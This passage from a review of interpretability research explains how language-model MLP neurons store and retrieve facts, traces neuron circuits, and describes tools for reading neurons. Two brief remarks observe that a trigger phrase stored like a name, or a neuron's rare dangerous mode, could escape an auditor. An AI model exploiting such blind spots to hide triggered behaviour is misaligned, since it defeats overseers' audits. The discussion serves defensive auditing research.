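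To find out which layers add the attributes, the researchers set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at that position to zero, then did the same with attention layers. Zeroing the early MLP layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. So the early MLP layers seem to add many attributes to the name's representation at once, and attention later selects the one needed to complete the prompt. The 88% may exaggerate what the MLP layers contribute, because the later layers were never trained on a stream missing ten layers' output. The experiment also doesn't show how the neurons compute the attributes.

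In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time, on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One case study covered 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Combining such tokens into units with their own meaning is called detokenisation.

For each term, they looked for neurons that fire on the two words together but not on either word with a different partner. They found many that made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on large numbers of unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, one neuron that responds to "prime factors" had 16 of its 20 strongest activations on pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

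Neurons that each respond to more than one phrase can still identify a single phrase as a group. When the researchers added up the activations of three neurons that all respond to "social security", the total separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. The other phrases that activate each neuron differ, so few inputs activate all three strongly. This arrangement suits names and compound terms because only one of them can end at any given token, so they don't interfere with each other. The result shows that a probe can identify the phrase by adding the activations, but not that the model does the same.

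### From a whole model to five layers

By the end of 2023, there was good evidence that early MLP layers look up facts and that their neurons respond to mixtures of phrases. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The examples of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan come from their series of posts, *Fact Finding* (December 2023).

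Google DeepMind's team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. Each prompt began with an example about Tiger Woods and golf, so that the example wouldn't favour any of the three sports. They acknowledge that the selection could include lucky guesses, since a model that guessed confidently about a thousand unknown athletes would get about a third of them right.

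The team then simplified the model from the output backwards:

1. They replaced each component's output at the end of the prompt with its output for an athlete in another sport, and let the change affect only the final prediction. A few attention heads had most of the effect, and they mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. Head 20 in layer 16 mattered most, partly because other important heads passed on what it had written.
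2. They replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear probe built from that head's weights. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.
3. They removed all the text before the name. The probe did only slightly worse, so the model looks up the sport whenever it reads the name, whether or not the prompt mentions sport.
4. They replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with averages, as in the probing test. Doing the same in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic, so those two layers must bring the parts of the name together.
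5. For names of two tokens, they also fixed the attention patterns and averaged the output of MLP layer 1. The input to layer 2 was then just the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

This left MLP layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons. Given the sum of two vectors, these five layers produced the right sport for 86% of the two-token athletes in a filtered set. The input is linear in the two names by construction, so anything that depends on the combination of names must arise inside these layers. The original model was right about all of the athletes, so the simplification lost some accuracy. Including the layers up to 15 raised accuracy to 94% in a similar test on all the athletes, but the team thinks the later layers mostly amplify what the earlier ones produced.

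### Do neurons read the name directly?

The simplest explanation that fits the mixed neurons of Gurnee and colleagues is the team's "single-step detokenization" hypothesis. Each neuron would detect a set of athletes directly from the name tokens and write all the known facts about them. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would effectively check for "Michael or Tim" and "Jordan or Duncan", so it would also fire on Tim Jordan. But each athlete would activate many neurons, each with a different set of other names, so the correct outputs would add up while the mistakes would mostly cancel.

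Google DeepMind's team derived three predictions from this hypothesis and tested each:

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The five layers work in parallel and don't need each other's output | Replace what one layer passes to another with its average | Predictions got clearly worse, especially without layer 2's output |
| The same neurons supply every fact about a person | Remove each neuron in turn and compare the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan | Very low correlations between facts |
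| Neurons that write the sport detect the combination of names themselves | Measure how much of the non-linear excess arises in those neurons | A median of about 23% |

In the last test, the team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames and measured each neuron's non-linear excess, its extra response to a full name, before and after its activation function. The increase is the part that the neuron creates itself. The team multiplied this increase by the neuron's direct effect on the head that extracts the sport, then added up the results for all the neurons. If these neurons read the name directly, the total should have matched the whole excess that reached the head. It was much smaller, so most of them must have been using combinations that earlier neurons had already detected.

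None of the three tests is conclusive alone. If layer 2 always doubled the surname's vector, for example, later layers would adapt to the doubled version, and averaging layer 2's output would do damage even though layer 2 had looked nothing up. The comparison of facts covers only one man, and the only moderately correlated pair was the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympics. The last test involved many subjective choices, and the team was reluctant to rely on it heavily. But the tests have different weaknesses, and all three contradict the simple version of the hypothesis, so that version is very probably wrong.

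### Hashing the name before looking it up

The other hypothesis has two stages. The first few MLP layers might scramble names using something like a hash function, which turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith". Later neurons could then look up the scrambled names.

A made-up example shows why scrambling would help. Suppose each name is the sum of two perpendicular token vectors, scaled to length 1, so that two names with one token in common have a dot product of 0.5. Suppose also that a basketball neuron's input weights are the sum of the vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and that scrambling reduces the dot product of 0.5 to 0.25.

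| Name | Neuron's input before scrambling | Neuron's input after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Tim Jordan | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

The neuron can't separate the players from the made-up names before scrambling, but a bias of −0.75 is enough to separate them afterwards. Different neurons could also look up different facts, such as a sport or a team's city, which would explain why the nine facts about Jordan depend on different neurons.

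Pure hashing requires no knowledge of any athlete, and even a layer with random weights can do some of it. If the hashing layers did nothing else, a probe trained on some athletes should do no better than chance on others in those layers. But the probe was already right about 50% of the time on the sum of the two name vectors, where chance was about 33%, and its accuracy rose fairly steadily from there. Pure hashing should also treat real and invented names alike, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for known names, even in layer 1.

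A third prediction did better. The team took two known names, $A$ and $B$, and swapped their surnames to get $C$ and $D$. They then calculated

$$\frac{\big\lVert \text{MLP}(A) + \text{MLP}(B) - \text{MLP}(C) - \text{MLP}(D)\big\rVert}{\big\lVert \text{MLP}(A) + \text{MLP}(B) - \text{MLP}(C') - \text{MLP}(D')\big\rVert},$$

where $C'$ and $D'$ are arbitrary unknown names. A linear layer would give 0. A layer that treated the swapped names like any other unknown names would give about 1. Most of the five layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. When the team shuffled each layer's weights at random, the scores fell to between 0.2 and 0.4.

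So training has made these layers break up the linear structure of names more than arbitrary weights would. This only weakly supports hashing specifically, because neurons that detect names directly would also produce a high score. The team favoured a partial version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers scramble names but also add some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. This version fits the results, but the team admits that it is extremely hard to falsify, because almost any gradual improvement in the probe's accuracy would also fit it.

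### The baseball neuron

The team did find one neuron that looked like part of a lookup. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 activates more on a randomly chosen baseball player than on a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. When the team replaced the neuron's activation with its average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284.

This neuron might only be amplifying a baseball signal from earlier layers. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it does some amplifying. To see whether it does anything else, the team removed its output direction and two other directions that promote baseball from its input weights. The neuron still ranked the athletes correctly 83% of the time. But earlier layers could represent baseball in some other direction, which this test would miss.

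They therefore tried a stricter test. They removed from each athlete's residual stream everything they could reproduce by combining the other athletes' streams, which should have left only information specific to that athlete. The neuron still did better than chance, at about 60%. The team then noticed that this result doesn't distinguish lookup of individual players from amplification, though it had seemed to show lookup. Suppose every baseball player's stream consists of one shared baseball direction plus a lot of random noise. Combining noisy examples reproduces the shared direction only imperfectly, so some of it survives the removal, and the neuron could be detecting that.

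This neuron is not as simple as its name suggests, because on Wikipedia it also fired on the first word of "External Links" and on part of "goalkeeping".

### Treating early layers as a table

The team still couldn't explain how the five layers find the right sport. It concluded that early MLP layers act as a "multi-token embedding". An ordinary token embedding is an entry in a table, so nobody expects to find intermediate steps in the one for "Paris". Names like Michael Jordan consist of several tokens, so they can't have their own entry. The early layers would provide the equivalent, a vector at the last token of the name from which later layers can read many facts linearly. The team guessed, but couldn't prove, that there is no simpler description of how the layers produce this vector. It recommended studying what the vector represents and how later layers use it.

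If early layers mainly assemble nearby tokens, removing more distant text should hardly change their output. A Google DeepMind team tested this by cutting passages of ordinary text to their last five tokens. The residual stream stayed much closer to the original in early layers than in later ones, with the similarity declining gradually over roughly the first ten layers. Cutting the text to a single token changed the residual stream much more, so early layers depend on nearby tokens. But the match was never perfect, even with ten tokens. It was closest for ordinary words and pieces of words, and much worse for punctuation and words like "and". Early layers therefore specialise in combining nearby tokens but also use some more distant text.

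The account may not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important for recall in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention.

### Adding up partial answers

After the model finds all the facts about a name, it still has to select the relevant one. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied this later step, again mainly in Pythia 2.8B, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each attention head and MLP layer directly raises the score of each possible answer. They also divided each head's contribution among the tokens it attends to.

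Some attention heads copy facts from the subject's name whatever the question is. One of them promotes "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads respond to the question and promote many countries, without favouring the right one. A third type does both. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also promote many countries, and the subject hardly affects which ones. "Italy" gets the highest score because both the name and the question support it, while the name mainly supports "Rome" and only the question supports "Spain".

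Chughtai and colleagues compare this to checking whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could add 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, add another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtract 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 6, −0.5 for 4 or 9, and −1.5 for 7. The Michael Jordan neuron has the same totals before its ReLU, but here no neuron has to detect the combination, because the final comparison between "yes" and "no" provides the threshold.

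A model can respond to a combination of conditions without any MLP layer computing a feature for that combination. A researcher who looks for a feature meaning "the country where the Colosseum is" might find only separate features for facts about the Colosseum and for countries. A trace that starts only from the name "Colosseum" would also miss the part of the explanation that involves the country features.

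The dataset was small and handwritten, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. They also found signs that, in larger models, the heads that read the question depend more on the subject. Attention heads may store some facts as well as move them. In 30% of the cases where an attention layer in GPT-2 produced the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights connect a token of the subject's name to that answer.

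### Why memorised facts may have no readable steps

Google DeepMind's team also gave a general reason for its failure. The team distinguished macrofeatures, which many examples share and which help to predict the answer, from microfeatures, which identify a single example or a few very similar ones. In image recognition, a vertical edge is a macrofeature. A network that detects edges can use them to recognise pictures outside its training data, and a researcher can identify the neurons that detect them.

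Pure memorisation is a task with no useful macrofeatures. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. A neuron halfway through such a lookup can only respond to some collection of individual people. The team writes a hypothetical neuron as

$$3 \times \text{is LeBron James} + 1 \times \text{is Aaron Judge} + \cdots$$

This description of the neuron is exact, but it only lists the neuron's activations. Training has found a set of neurons whose activations together produce the right answers, and the list for any single neuron doesn't need to have any meaning.

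The argument is convincing about what a network can do, but less convincing about what trained networks do. The definition of memorisation allows a network to have one neuron per athlete, which would be perfectly readable. The case for unreadable neurons therefore also needs the premise that readable arrangements waste space or that training is unlikely to find them.

It is also unclear how well the argument applies to athletes. The 50% accuracy on the sum of the name vectors shows that names contain some clues to the sport. The team calls such tasks memorisation with "rules of thumb". English plurals are another example, since most nouns add "s" but a few, like "child", have to be memorised. Facts about one person also tend to go together, such as playing in the NBA and playing basketball. Wherever such patterns exist, representing them can help a network, and researchers have some chance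 of finding them.

The experiment also covered a very small part of what these layers store. Recording one of three sports for 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits, while the five layers have roughly 250 million weights. A neuron that looks meaningless on athletes' names might make more sense alongside the other facts it helps to store. However, the team also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, so it knew everything the networks had to store. It found these networks no easier to interpret, but didn't publish the results.

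Some evidence suggests that memorisation and general computation use different parts of the weights. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* measures how sharply a model's average loss responds to changing the weights in a given direction. The average loss responds strongly to changes in directions used for general computation, because these affect many examples, and hardly at all to changes in directions used for a memorised item, which affect only a few. If the two are partly separate, researchers who can't explain how a model looks up athletes may still be able to explain its more general computations.

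A goal that shapes a model's choices across many situations would be a macrofeature, so this argument doesn't rule out tracing its inputs. But a model might behave differently only after one particular phrase. It could store that phrase the way it stores an athlete's name, and a researcher might then be unable to follow how the early layers recognise it, even if the later effects were easy to trace.

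### Building layers that store facts

Another way to find out whether stored facts need to be readable is to construct an MLP layer that stores them. Such a layer needs a minimum number of parameters. Storing which of 1,000 possible answers belongs to each of 1,000 names takes at least $1{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10,000 bits. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, the number of parameters has to grow at least as fast as the number of names times the logarithm of the number of answers. Several studies have found that trained language models store facts at about this rate.

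Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculated weights that achieve the same rate for some kinds of input and output vectors, without using gradient descent. Their layer turns each name into a short code, which a linear map expands into a vector that gives the right answer the highest score. It needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions.

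Some of the same researchers found a simpler design, which Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *MLPs are Hebbians*. If $k_i$ is the vector for name $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector for its answer, the layer is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\,(Ak_i \odot Gk_i)^{\top}.$$

The input matrices $A$ and $G$ contain random numbers, and the output matrix $B$ stores all the facts. For an input $k_j$, the layer adds up every stored answer $v_i$, weighted approximately in proportion to $(k_i \cdot k_j)^2$. Squaring has the same effect as the scrambling in the basketball example, which turned a dot product of 0.5 into 0.25. The right answer therefore gets a large weight and the others get small ones, and adding neurons reduces the remaining noise. In effect, a single layer hashes the name with its random input weights and looks it up with its output weights.

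Each neuron in this layer responds to a random pattern, and its output vector mixes all the stored answers, so no neuron stands for a name or a kind of fact. The number of parameters still grows at the optimal rate when the names and answers have evenly spread vectors. Garcia and colleagues also note that models that store facts in individual neurons scale worse. A network that has to store many facts can therefore do so without readable neurons, and may do it better that way.

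Trained networks may still be more readable than this. Even the best of these constructions, which fits its weights to the data instead of choosing them at random, needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent. Training must therefore find a more compact arrangement, which could have structure that people can understand. The results on names in Pythia also suggest such structure, since its trained layers behaved differently from shuffled ones. The theory also covers only arbitrary facts in a one-layer transformer, while real facts have patterns and real models can spread a lookup over several layers.

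The researchers also showed that someone can change the facts in such a layer without understanding its neurons. They trained a one-layer transformer to use a fixed MLP layer that stored who wrote each book, then replaced the whole layer with one that stored a revised list. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether the changes worked, carried over to other wordings and left other facts unchanged. The best existing editing method scored 0.550. Replacing a whole layer would be much harder in an ordinary language model, where the layers that store facts also do other work.

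### A later verdict on the project

*Fact Finding* took the equivalent of six to seven months of full-time work. One of the researchers later wrote that the idea had been worth trying but the results were fairly negative, and that other approaches, such as transcoders, looked more promising. The researcher still trusted the circuit analysis more than most studies of factual recall, but thought the project had taken too long and that little later work had built on it. The experience also made the researcher more doubtful that anyone could fully reverse-engineer a language model.

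That doubt seems reasonable about a complete account of how these five layers work. It may be too strong about neurons in general, if Cammarata is right that most neurons in one 2025 model have a single main function.

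## Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons

The most direct way to trace a computation would be through the model's own neurons, since this needs no transcoder and never stops at an error node. Interpretability researchers mostly moved away from neurons after 2023 because so few seemed readable. Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their small model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks most neurons in modern models are understandable.

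Newer models and better tools explain part of the change, but researchers have also changed what they count as a unit and which of its activations they try to explain.

### Positive and negative activations

Four made-up cases show how the sign of a gated neuron's activation, $\text{Swish}(g) \times u$, depends on its two readings of the residual stream:

| Gate $g$ | Second reading $u$ | Activation |
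|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

Unless $u$ is extreme, the activation is large only when the gate is open, meaning that $g$ is clearly positive. The sign of $u$ then determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the stream or subtracts it. Since the two cases have different triggers and opposite effects, researchers can treat them as two units, which Cammarata calls the neuron's poles. A single description of both poles would make the neuron look like a mixture even when each pole has one clear role.

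Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes the token "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only for negative activations, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

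Most neurons also activate slightly on nearly every token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If so, a good description needs to cover only these two extremes. The weak activations in between are harder to describe, and researchers can ignore them only if their combined effect is small.

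### A small circuit for verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features. They used a standard set of prompts that require a model to match a verb to its subject. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher logit than "is" after "The parents", and "like" a higher logit than "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts to find a circuit and another 40 to test it.

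To test a circuit, they kept its units and set all other units of the same kind to their average activation. If $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{no units})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{no units})}.$$

A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. A reverse test averaged out only the circuit, which should give a score of 0 by the same formula. Attention layers kept running in both tests, so a circuit of neurons accounts only for the MLP layers' contribution.

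Earlier studies had found neurons much less suitable for circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to those studies' choice of units, the dimensions of the MLP layer's output vector. Each dimension is a weighted sum over all the layer's hidden neurons, and nothing in the architecture encourages it to have a meaning of its own. Each hidden neuron, however, has its own nonlinearity, which makes training more likely to align meanings with individual neurons. Using the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

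They also changed how they score each unit's importance. The common method, integrated gradients, averages a unit's gradient over several steps between two prompts. This takes many passes through the model and can be noisy. Their alternative, RelP, takes a single backward pass through a linearised version of the model. On each prompt it holds the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, as an attribution graph does, along with the part of each Swish function that makes it curved. The score of a unit $v$ is then

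$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $x'$ is the version with the subject's number changed.

RelP needs a special rule for gated neurons. With the curved part of Swish fixed at a value $s$, the activation is $s\,g\,u$, where $g$ is the gate reading and $u$ is the second reading. Multiplying each reading by the activation's derivative with respect to it gives $s\,g\,u$ in both cases, so the total is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves both, which keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer. The two readings always get equal credit, even if one is nearly constant and the other determines which inputs activate the neuron. So RelP, like the transcoder formula, doesn't show how a neuron combines its inputs.

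Of the model's more than 450,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. SAE features did no better for circuits of the same size. The neurons also did well when the researchers searched for the circuit without the paired prompts, which matters because most interesting behaviours have no matching counterexample. The benchmark didn't compare neurons with transcoders, so it doesn't show which are better for tracing inputs through an MLP layer.

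The inputs to these neurons were much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and measured each one's direct effect on later ones, blocking any path through the neurons in between. They had to keep roughly 100,000 of these connections, or about 100 per neuron, to get above 80% faithfulness. A list of 200 neurons is short enough for a person to read, but 100 inputs for each of them would be too many.

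### Dallas and Texas in another model

Arora and colleagues then applied the method to the capital of the state containing Dallas, the question that Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 257 neurons had attribution scores above a cutoff. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful, and these fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude:

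| Group | What some of its neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Capital | The word in English (layer 3), the word in several languages (layer 4), Washington, D.C. (layer 19) |
| State | The word in English (layer 0), the word in several languages (layer 2), broader meanings (layer 4), statehood (layer 19) |
| Dallas | Mainly Houston (layer 0), various places in Texas (layer 5) |
| Texas | Texas (layers 6 and 21) |
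| Say a capital | Contexts that mention capitals (layers 17 to 23) |
| Say Austin | Words ending in "un" (layer 30), with two more neurons in layer 31 |

The first two groups contain a step that isn't visible in the simplified graph for Claude, where features were merged. Neurons tied to an English word come first, and neurons for the same meaning in several languages follow one or two layers later. This order is consistent with the model building the abstract, multilingual neurons from the English ones, but the researchers didn't test that by switching off the English neurons to see whether the multilingual ones stop firing.

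The researchers tested each group's effect on the answer by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the top answer in a way that fitted its label. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. A single neuron from the "say a capital" group also had a surprisingly large effect. On 50 similar questions, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

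A different model, analyzed with a different method, gave the same six groups, which is impressive. However, the researchers already knew which groups they hoped to find when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, and the other 234 also had high scores. Before that, they had excluded 12 neurons by hand. The steering results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how well the labels fit, but they concern the neurons' outputs, not their inputs. Like the first attribution graphs, the trace doesn't explain why a head moved information about Dallas to the end of the prompt.

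Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built an automated system that groups the neurons and describes each group.

### Telling a word from its role

It is hard to tell from a short description whether a neuron responds to "state" as a word or as a concept. Python code allows a cleaner test, because a keyword like "break" can either end a loop or be just text, as in `print("break time")`.

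Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, used this contrast on a sparse eight-layer model that OpenAI had trained on Python code. The study covers 106 concepts, of which 43 are kinds of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 are built-in names, such as `print`. For each concept, Wilam generated many valid programs and recorded which units of each MLP layer were consistently active at the last token, whatever else the program contained. For the 58 concepts with a suitable keyword, Wilam also wrote 50 "checker" programs that contain the keyword only in a string, a comment, a variable name or a similar place. Units active in the real programs but not in the checkers count as concept-only. Their share of all the units for a concept rises and then falls through the model:

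| Kind of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-statement keywords, such as `break` and `import` | 0.1% | 23.1% | 30.4% | 17.6% |
| Other keywords, such as `for` and `if` | 0.0% | 6.3% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Built-in names, such as `print` | 0.0% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

This fits the usual view that early layers represent words and later layers represent their roles. The figures for built-in names are low partly because Wilam kept only units that were active in every syntactic setting, which excludes units that respond only to particular uses of a name such as `print`.

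Counting only strongly active units raises the concept-only share at layer 5 to 62.5% for the single-statement keywords, but that is only 10 of 16 units, summed over six keywords. The share is 32 of 55 for the other keywords and 0 of 36 for built-in names.

The units in this study are dimensions of the MLP layer's output, the kind of unit that made circuits 100 times larger in Llama. Wilam argues that they are meaningful here because most of them are exactly zero on any given input. A "concept-only" unit may also not be specific to one concept. A unit that is active at the end of any short statement could be missing from the checkers and so count as specific to `break`, `pass` and `import` alike. These three do share concept-only units with the other single-statement keywords, which Wilam takes as a sign that the model organises code by structure instead of meaning. Switching the units off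 would help decide between the two readings, but Wilam made no interventions.

For a few neurons, the path from words to an abstract property is short enough to read from the weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the only inputs are token and position embeddings and what attention has copied from earlier tokens. The difficulty is that an attention head divides its scores by their total over the whole text, so the influence of each word depends on all the others. Gibson found that this total is fairly stable for heads that spread their attention widely and pay little attention to content. Measuring it once, on a single "calibration" text, is then enough. With the current token and position fixed, the combined input from six such heads to neuron $j$ becomes approximately

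$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i\; c_j(x_i),$$

where $\text{pos}_i$ says how much the heads usually attend to position $i$, and $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed score for the token there.

This gives each neuron a score for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that never occur in the calibration text. For neuron 704, the highest-scoring tokens include "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "NHS", while the lowest include "favor", "color", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English by adding up small amounts of evidence from individual words. Gibson found over a hundred neurons that are sensitive to the surrounding text in this way, many with an obvious theme.

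Attention does most of the combining across words, and neuron 704 applies a soft threshold to the result. The sum over words is already in the residual stream when the neuron reads it, so a linear probe could find the variety of English there too. The neuron therefore doesn't compute a new feature in the sense of the Michael Jordan example. The method also depends on reading embeddings directly, which is possible only in the first layer.

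### Sorting a neuron's reasons for firing

In later layers, a neuron's inputs are other neurons, and they can differ from one text to the next. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire take this into account by describing a neuron through the circuits it belongs to. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. For a given firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove the neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output. Together these make up the firing's subcircuit.
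2. They cluster the subcircuits from many firings into "modes", so that firings with similar causes and uses belong together.
3. AI agents run experiments on the neuron and write a short description of what it does, which the researchers then test.

One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Someone who read only the texts that activate it might call it polysemantic and give up. The table below uses invented inputs and uses to show how subcircuits could separate the two modes:

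| Text | Earlier neurons driving it | Later neurons using it | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ski trip from Denver | Denver, mountain resorts | US states | Colorado |
| A football game in Boulder | Boulder, college sport | US states | Colorado |
| A funnel cloud near a farm | Storms, funnel shapes | Weather damage | Tornado |

Both modes use the same fixed input weights and write the same output vector, but different earlier neurons push the neuron over its threshold in each mode, and different later neurons respond. Averaging over all the neuron's firings would mostly show the inputs for Colorado and might hide those for tornadoes.

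Rare modes are easy to miss. If 2% of a neuron's strong firings came from mentions of tornadoes, a random sample of 50 strong firings would contain none of them about 36% of the time. An auditor would face the same problem when looking for a usually harmless neuron with a rare dangerous use.

According to Tigges and colleagues, most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. A judge model given a neuron's written description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient because a description as rough as "the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost as well. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable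 damage.

The most convincing evidence that the descriptions capture a neuron's inputs is that models used them to write new text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if a description had picked up only an accidental property of the sampled texts. But this tests only whether the described trigger is enough to activate the neuron, which could also have other triggers.

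### How much of the activity matters

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest activations in each layer on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

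From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model without experts, Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so seem to have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. The 90% figure depends on human judgement about what counts as one job. It also measures something different from the experiment on Goodfire's model, which shows that few activations matter at a time. That could be true even if each neuron did five unrelated things.

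Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with how many weak activations one includes, and the essay describes it as a rough guide. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. An audit tool that used only the text before each activation listed some of that neuron's activations as unrelated jobs, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to follow.

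The essay also suggests that the remaining mixtures arise through what it calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's range expands during training from what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is common, some neurons become abstract by starting with a piece of a word and gradually adding other expressions with the same meaning. Tracing the finished neuron would reveal separate inputs for "diy" and "do it yourself", but not which came first. Recursive generalisation would also explain why the things a neuron detects are usually related. Superposition, by contrast, predicts that a network will often combine unrelated things because they seldom occur together.

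So far, the evidence in language models consists of examples and small samples. Cammarata's most complete case is an image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after some changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. This is a good reason to doubt that mixed neurons are unavoidable, although a language model has to store far more unrelated facts than an image classifier does.

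### Reading what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap study neurons through their outputs. A neuron may fire on many unrelated texts, but it can only add or subtract one vector, so in Part 2 of their work they call it a "context-gated steering vector". To describe that vector in words, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

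An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from the middle of the model directly by the output matrix $W_U$ to see which tokens it promotes. This assumes that directions have the same meaning in every layer, and it often gives nonsense in the earlier ones. The J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers usually do to a vector. For layer $\ell$ it computes an average Jacobian,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

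where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},\,t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. The average runs over positions in 1,000 prompts. Applying the lens to a vector $h$ gives a score for every token:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big).$$

The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context. For a neuron, $h$ is its output vector, with the sign reversed for the negative pole. A description based on the texts that activate neuron 2760 missed "John" because those texts have little else in common, but the neuron's output is easy to name.

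The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model. This seriously limits its use for studying how words become concepts, since much of that happens early, as it did for athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. An improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

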